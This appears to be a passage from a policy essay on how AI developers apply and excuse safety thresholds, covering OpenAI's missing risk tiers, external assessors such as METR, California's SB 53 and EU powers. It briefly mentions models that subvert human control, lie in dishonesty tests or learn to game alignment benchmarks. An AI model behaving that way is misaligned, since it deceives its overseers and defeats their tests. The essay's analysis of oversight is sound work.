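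OpenAI was also preparing to change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on 18 August, the day the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework to suit future models. OpenAI may well have needed better rules, since the old ones said little about how to continue development safely at the Critical level. But revising a promise while it is being tested makes it harder for outsiders to establish what the developer owed them.

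The pauses did much to achieve the promise's purpose, which was to prevent dangerous work before adequate protections existed, but they fell short of its most natural meaning. Because the wording can be read in several ways, OpenAI could plausibly deny a breach even in the case where it acted most cautiously.

### The missing risk tiers

A later complaint against OpenAI depended much less on judgment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fitted new laws in California and Europe. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

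OpenAI then published safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three gave a tier for any of the four categories, so 12 ratings were missing. Anyone could check this by reading the reports, without estimating a model's abilities or knowing what its developer believed.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed all these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how that approach met legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had brought to public attention. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would depend on whether it had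 promised to publish them.

This omission doesn't fit well with the idea that companies break rules mainly where they have an excuse. OpenAI had little to gain from it, since publishing 12 ratings would have been a tiny burden compared with pausing a training run. Unless the company wanted to avoid the consequences of a high tier, poor coordination between the staff who wrote the framework and those who wrote the safety reports would explain the omission better than a deliberate breach. Lapses can be unintentional whether or not outsiders can see them.

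### Direction, cost and excuse

For each decision, the table lists what the company stood to lose by taking the stricter course and the reason it gave, or could have given, for not taking it.

| Decision | Direction | Cost of the stricter course | Excuse for the cheaper one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and biology, May 2025 | Stricter | Moderate | Not used: danger unproven |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Cheaper | Delay or retraining | Designed for programming |
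| xAI: Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, September 2025 | Cheaper | Delay, retraining or removal of the mode | None in the model card |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | Met the limit by one point | None | None needed |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex and hacking, February 2026 | Stricter | Moderate, with safeguards ready | Not used: danger unproven |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex and autonomy, February 2026 | Cheaper | Safeguards still unfinished | Ambiguous wording, proxy tests and expert judgment |
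| Google: Deep Think update, February 2026 | Cheaper, according to critics | New evaluations, possibly a delay | Same underlying model |
| OpenAI: models in the Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Cheaper | A halt to development | Review unfinished, vague threshold |
| OpenAI: Astra, August 2026 | Stricter, with a partial halt | Weeks of delay and extra computing | Not used: danger unproven |
| OpenAI: risk tiers, June to September 2026 | Omitted | Very low | Another framework covered the main risks |

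Apart from Grok 4.1 and the missing tiers, five decisions went in the more lenient direction and three in the stricter one. That is weak evidence of a bias. If each decision were a fair coin toss, at least five out of eight would go in the lenient direction 36% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the decisions were independent, and half the rows in the table concern a single company.

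The cases also don't consistently show companies being stricter when they would lose little by it. GPT-5.3-Codex fits that pattern, but Astra does not. The companies' excuses only partly match the prediction. OpenAI cited ambiguity and judgment in February, whereas xAI relied on an exception that its framework did not contain. The only result just inside a numerical limit came from a company that had already released two models with scores outside it.

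A larger problem is how these cases became public. Watchdogs and journalists look for broken promises, while companies announce their precautions. Neither group has much reason to publicise a routine decision that a model is below a threshold, though a deniable breach would be hardest to see in such a decision. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds in each of three categories, so a company with similar rules that releases five models a year makes about 30 of these decisions. Most are probably easy, but nobody outside the company knows how many were close or how those were decided. The proportion of cheaper decisions in the table therefore depends on who publicised the cases as well as on how the companies behaved.

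Researchers who studied German banks had tens of thousands of loans and could count the defaults. This section covers ten decisions, with no agreed measure of the truth and several possible motives for each. The same safety report could have come from staff who knowingly bent a rule, had persuaded themselves that it did not apply, or read it differently.

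## Ways to make a breach harder to excuse, and what they cost

A developer can excuse a doubtful decision because outsiders rarely have the evidence to contradict it and doubt usually counts in the developer's favour. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors examine some of their records, and California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A stricter rule could treat every model as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. Developers could also decide how to interpret their thresholds before seeing any test results. These measures make false excuses harder to sustain, but they also burden developers that are telling the truth.

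### Assessors with access to the evidence

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to its internal tools, which it calls "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. METR's staff can see such material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

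METR had already been checking Anthropic's judgments about automated AI research. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

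A second review, by METR, examined a closer case. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling of the rate of progress is part of its threshold for automated AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's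 early warning threshold.

Outsiders who read only the public report would have thought the company was sure it was below the threshold. METR could correct that impression because it had seen the private version, but it could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. In its main analysis, scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Uncertainty in the scores alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with good access, an honest assessor and an honest company could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

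The public also has to trust the assessor. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the evidence Anthropic had redacted, but Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that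 it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Two of the assessors have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms, including a rule that OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

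| Assessor | Length of access | What it can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Results of its risk assessments | Certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Two reports, including an account of their limits | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
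| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | One report, on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but it could keep a finding from the public until after a release.

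The assessors in all four assignments are examining whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, not whether a model has reached the company's High or Critical threshold. Their work is relevant to the safeguards OpenAI left unfinished for GPT-5.3-Codex, but not to its judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Transluce's terms would also have prevented an assessor from telling the public about the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

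Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that any of this amounts to supervision. Gyges argues that METR's staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw their access whenever it likes. METR has published two disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't just keep quiet. But neither forced the company into an expensive pause, so they are little evidence of what would happen if an assessor's finding forced one.

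### Binding a developer to its own words

Under California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan and Forlini.

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI violated the law at least three times in 2026, partly because of the missing risk tiers. OpenAI disputes this, and no penalty has become public. Even if a court counted each of the 12 missing ratings as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million, probably far less than the cost of pausing a large training run.

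The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Staff who have convinced themselves of a favourable reading of a threshold are acting in good faith. A court would then have to decide whether their reading was reasonable, which is hard when the wording is vague and the evidence is mixed.

A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anyone could see that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing, but nobody could have counted the omissions if the company had promised only a "holistic risk assessment". A careful company has the same incentive, because it might break a precise promise by accident. Anthropic softened its commitments less than two months after the law took effect. However, Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change a year earlier, so the law was probably not the main cause.

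California could counter this by requiring companies to give more detail in their safety frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what they say. Those bodies can check little if a framework is vague, but if the state required the wrong details, companies would still spend effort on them.

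The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would accept independent audits and have a board-level committee review their internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce these promises. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies must hire auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved the result. To check the company's conclusion as well, the auditor would need to know what the company means by phrases such as "significantly help".

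The European Commission can go further, because since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For threshold decisions, the power to evaluate models matters more than the fines, because the Commission doesn't have to accept the developer's choice of tests. But that power may not reach every model. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers companies' internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

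### Making the developer bear the doubt

A regulator could also reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to treat a model as over a threshold, and apply the corresponding safeguards, unless they can show that it is below. Anthropic and OpenAI have made such precautionary designations voluntarily, but a compulsory rule would apply even when caution was inconvenient.

Reversing the burden of proof gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, whereas ambiguous results are otherwise convenient for it. Suppose 30 of 100 models are over the threshold, and the developer uses the quick test from the earlier example, which 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass. A pass is weak evidence of danger, so a developer that acts only on proof could release all 100 without stronger safeguards. If it had to apply those safeguards to every model that passed, it would cover 28 or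 29 of the dangerous models, but also 42 of the 70 harmless ones. A better test that only 10% of harmless models passed would reduce these false alarms to seven.

In its May review, METR considered Opus 4.6 low-risk but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Under a strict reversed burden of proof, the model would have needed safeguards until better evidence arrived, even though METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

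How likely a harm must be to justify a safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs. A filter that costs a hundredth as much as the harm it would prevent is worth having if the chance of that harm is above 1%, while a long pause that costs half as much as the harm is worth it only above 50%. A regulator that required the same degree of certainty for both would either tolerate risks that are cheap to prevent or impose very expensive pauses over false alarms.

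The developer would also keep some discretion. A company that can no longer give itself the benefit of the doubt about capabilities might do so about its safeguards instead. If the standard of proof were too high for any model to meet, every model would get the same designation, and outsiders would learn nothing from it.

### Deciding what the words mean before testing

Much of a developer's ability to excuse a breach comes from interpreting a vague threshold after seeing the results. A more precise threshold would leave less room for this, but it takes more effort to set. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, analyses when precision is worth that effort.

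Lawmakers can write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which settles in advance what is allowed, or a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which leaves a court to decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers must find the right answer for situations that may never arise. But a standard is harder to use, because drivers must predict the court's decision and the court must then make it. Kaplow concluded that rules are better when similar cases come up often, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

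Suppose experts need 100 days to write a precise threshold and 10 to write a vague one, and each decision then takes 3 days under the precise version and 13 under the vague one. The precise version saves time overall once the company has made more than nine decisions. A company that releases five models a year needs almost two years to make nine decisions about one threshold, and by then its tests may be out of date. On these numbers, it makes more sense to be precise about steps that recur for every threshold, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, when testing must finish and who signs the decision. A threshold for automating AI research is a poor candidate for precision, since a company will face few such decisions and each will be different.

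Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards is mainly about the cost of working out and communicating what the law requires. AI developers also apply their standards to themselves, which strengthens the case for rules. A vague threshold saves days, but a biased reading of it can do the public more harm than those days are worth.

An easier solution is to keep the vague threshold but fix its interpretation before testing. The developer could publish the tests it plans to run, the scores it would treat as doubtful and its answers to some hypothetical borderline cases. It could give dangerous or easily spoiled tests to an assessor instead of publishing them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's explanation of how it read "in conjunction with" appeared in the safety report for a model that benefited from that reading. If OpenAI had published the same explanation a year earlier, critics could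 still have called the reading wrong, but they would have had less reason to say it was chosen to suit the model.

Staff who commit early to an interpretation don't yet know which one will help them. They may have a good idea, though, because earlier models often show what to expect. Staff can also still choose easy tests, and they need some way to abandon a test that turns out to be flawed. If the company published every change and the reason for it, outsiders could count how many made a release easier.

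Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for much of this. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment benchmarks has merely learned to game them in training.

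A company can therefore comply with the letter of a precise rule without serving its purpose. xAI could meet its limit with a dishonesty rate of 49%, although a model that lies in almost half of such tests is hardly trustworthy. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was also consistent with an indicator at 1.97. A vaguer threshold would have forced each company to discuss how worrying its result was, but would also have given it more freedom to call the result acceptable.

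### When honest experts try to look careful

Suspicious observers can also push an honest expert into bad decisions. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed this in *Bad Reputation* (2003) with the garage example described earlier, where customers fear that the mechanic is a cheat who always replaces the engine.

If a customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one, and an honest mechanic does too, customers who expect honest mechanics to do the right repair will come as long as they think the chance of a cheat is at most two thirds. Each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is a cheat, because a cheat always fits one and an honest mechanic does so half the time. If customers start by putting the chance of a cheat at 1%, it reaches 56% after seven new engines in a row. An eighth would raise it to 72%, and nobody would come again.

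If the eighth car needs an engine, an honest mechanic gains 1 by fitting it but loses all future business. Doing a useless tune-up instead loses the mechanic 2 but proves he is not the cheat, who never does one, so he can then earn 1 from every later customer. At any discount factor above 0.75, the tune-up is worth more to him than fitting the engine. The eighth customer foresees this and stays away, so the same temptation arises with the seventh car, and so on back to the first. Ely and Välimäki proved that the honest mechanic's average earnings approach zero as he becomes more patient.

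This collapse requires several conditions:

- The suspicious action is sometimes the right one.
- Customers can't find out afterwards whether the repair was necessary.
- Each customer cares only about their own car, so nobody takes a risk to learn something that would help later customers.
- Once customers stay away, they get no new evidence about the mechanic.

AI developers meet some of these conditions. A decision that a model is below a threshold is often correct, but a long run of such decisions looks suspicious, and outsiders may never learn which were right. A complete collapse is unlikely, however, because regulators deal with the same developer repeatedly and can keep watching it even when they distrust it.

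A milder version of the useless tune-up is more plausible, in which a developer blocks harmless biology questions or spends its safety staff's time on impressive tests that reveal little. Regulators would encourage this if they judged a developer by how often it found its models dangerous. An assessor who can examine the evidence reduces the problem, much as a second mechanic could confirm that the engine needed replacing. An honest developer then has less need to prove its character through unnecessary caution.

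### What better monitoring can achieve

Michihiro Kandori proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1992) that when everyone sees a more informative signal, the players can still reach every equilibrium payoff they could before, and often new ones.

The reason is that people with a clear signal can always blur it. Suppose diners get a good meal 90% of the time when the cook works hard and 20% of the time when the cook slacks. If a coin toss replaces one report in five, good reports follow hard work 82% of the time and slacking 26% of the time, and the most that a known normal firm can earn falls from 1.86 to 1.68. Diners with the original reports could toss the coin themselves, so they can do anything that diners with blurred reports can. They can also use the extra information to punish the firm less for bad luck.

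In Kandori's result, clearer signals enlarge the set of possible equilibria, which can include worse outcomes as well as better ones, so they don't guarantee better conduct. The result also applies only to public signals. When a company redacts an assessor's finding, the assessor learns more about the company but the public may not.

Better monitoring does not preserve a normal firm's reputation either. Suppose an assessor improves the reports so that 99% are good when the firm works hard and only 5% when it slacks. One bad report then lowers a reputation of 0.99 to about 0.90, compared with 0.983 under the noisier reports in the earlier example. This makes a lapse more damaging, but the loss is still tiny when the firm's reputation is high enough. As long as hard work can produce a bad report, the theorem of Cripps and colleagues applies and the normal firm's reputation fades.

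Clearer signals also make the firm's reputation fade faster. If the firm cuts corners one period in ten, the odds that it is committed go from 99 to 1 in favour to 99 to 1 against in 60 to 75 periods, instead of a little over 400. If outsiders received equally clear signals about an AI developer's four threshold decisions a year, they would detect this rate of cheating in 15 to 19 years, instead of about a century.

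Observers lose little when a reputation fades for this reason, because accurate reports also let them discipline a firm they know to be normal. At this level of accuracy, such a firm can earn up to 1.99 per period, almost as much as if customers saw its effort directly. Customers no longer need to believe that the firm would always keep its promise, but they must react to every bad report, including the few that follow honest work.
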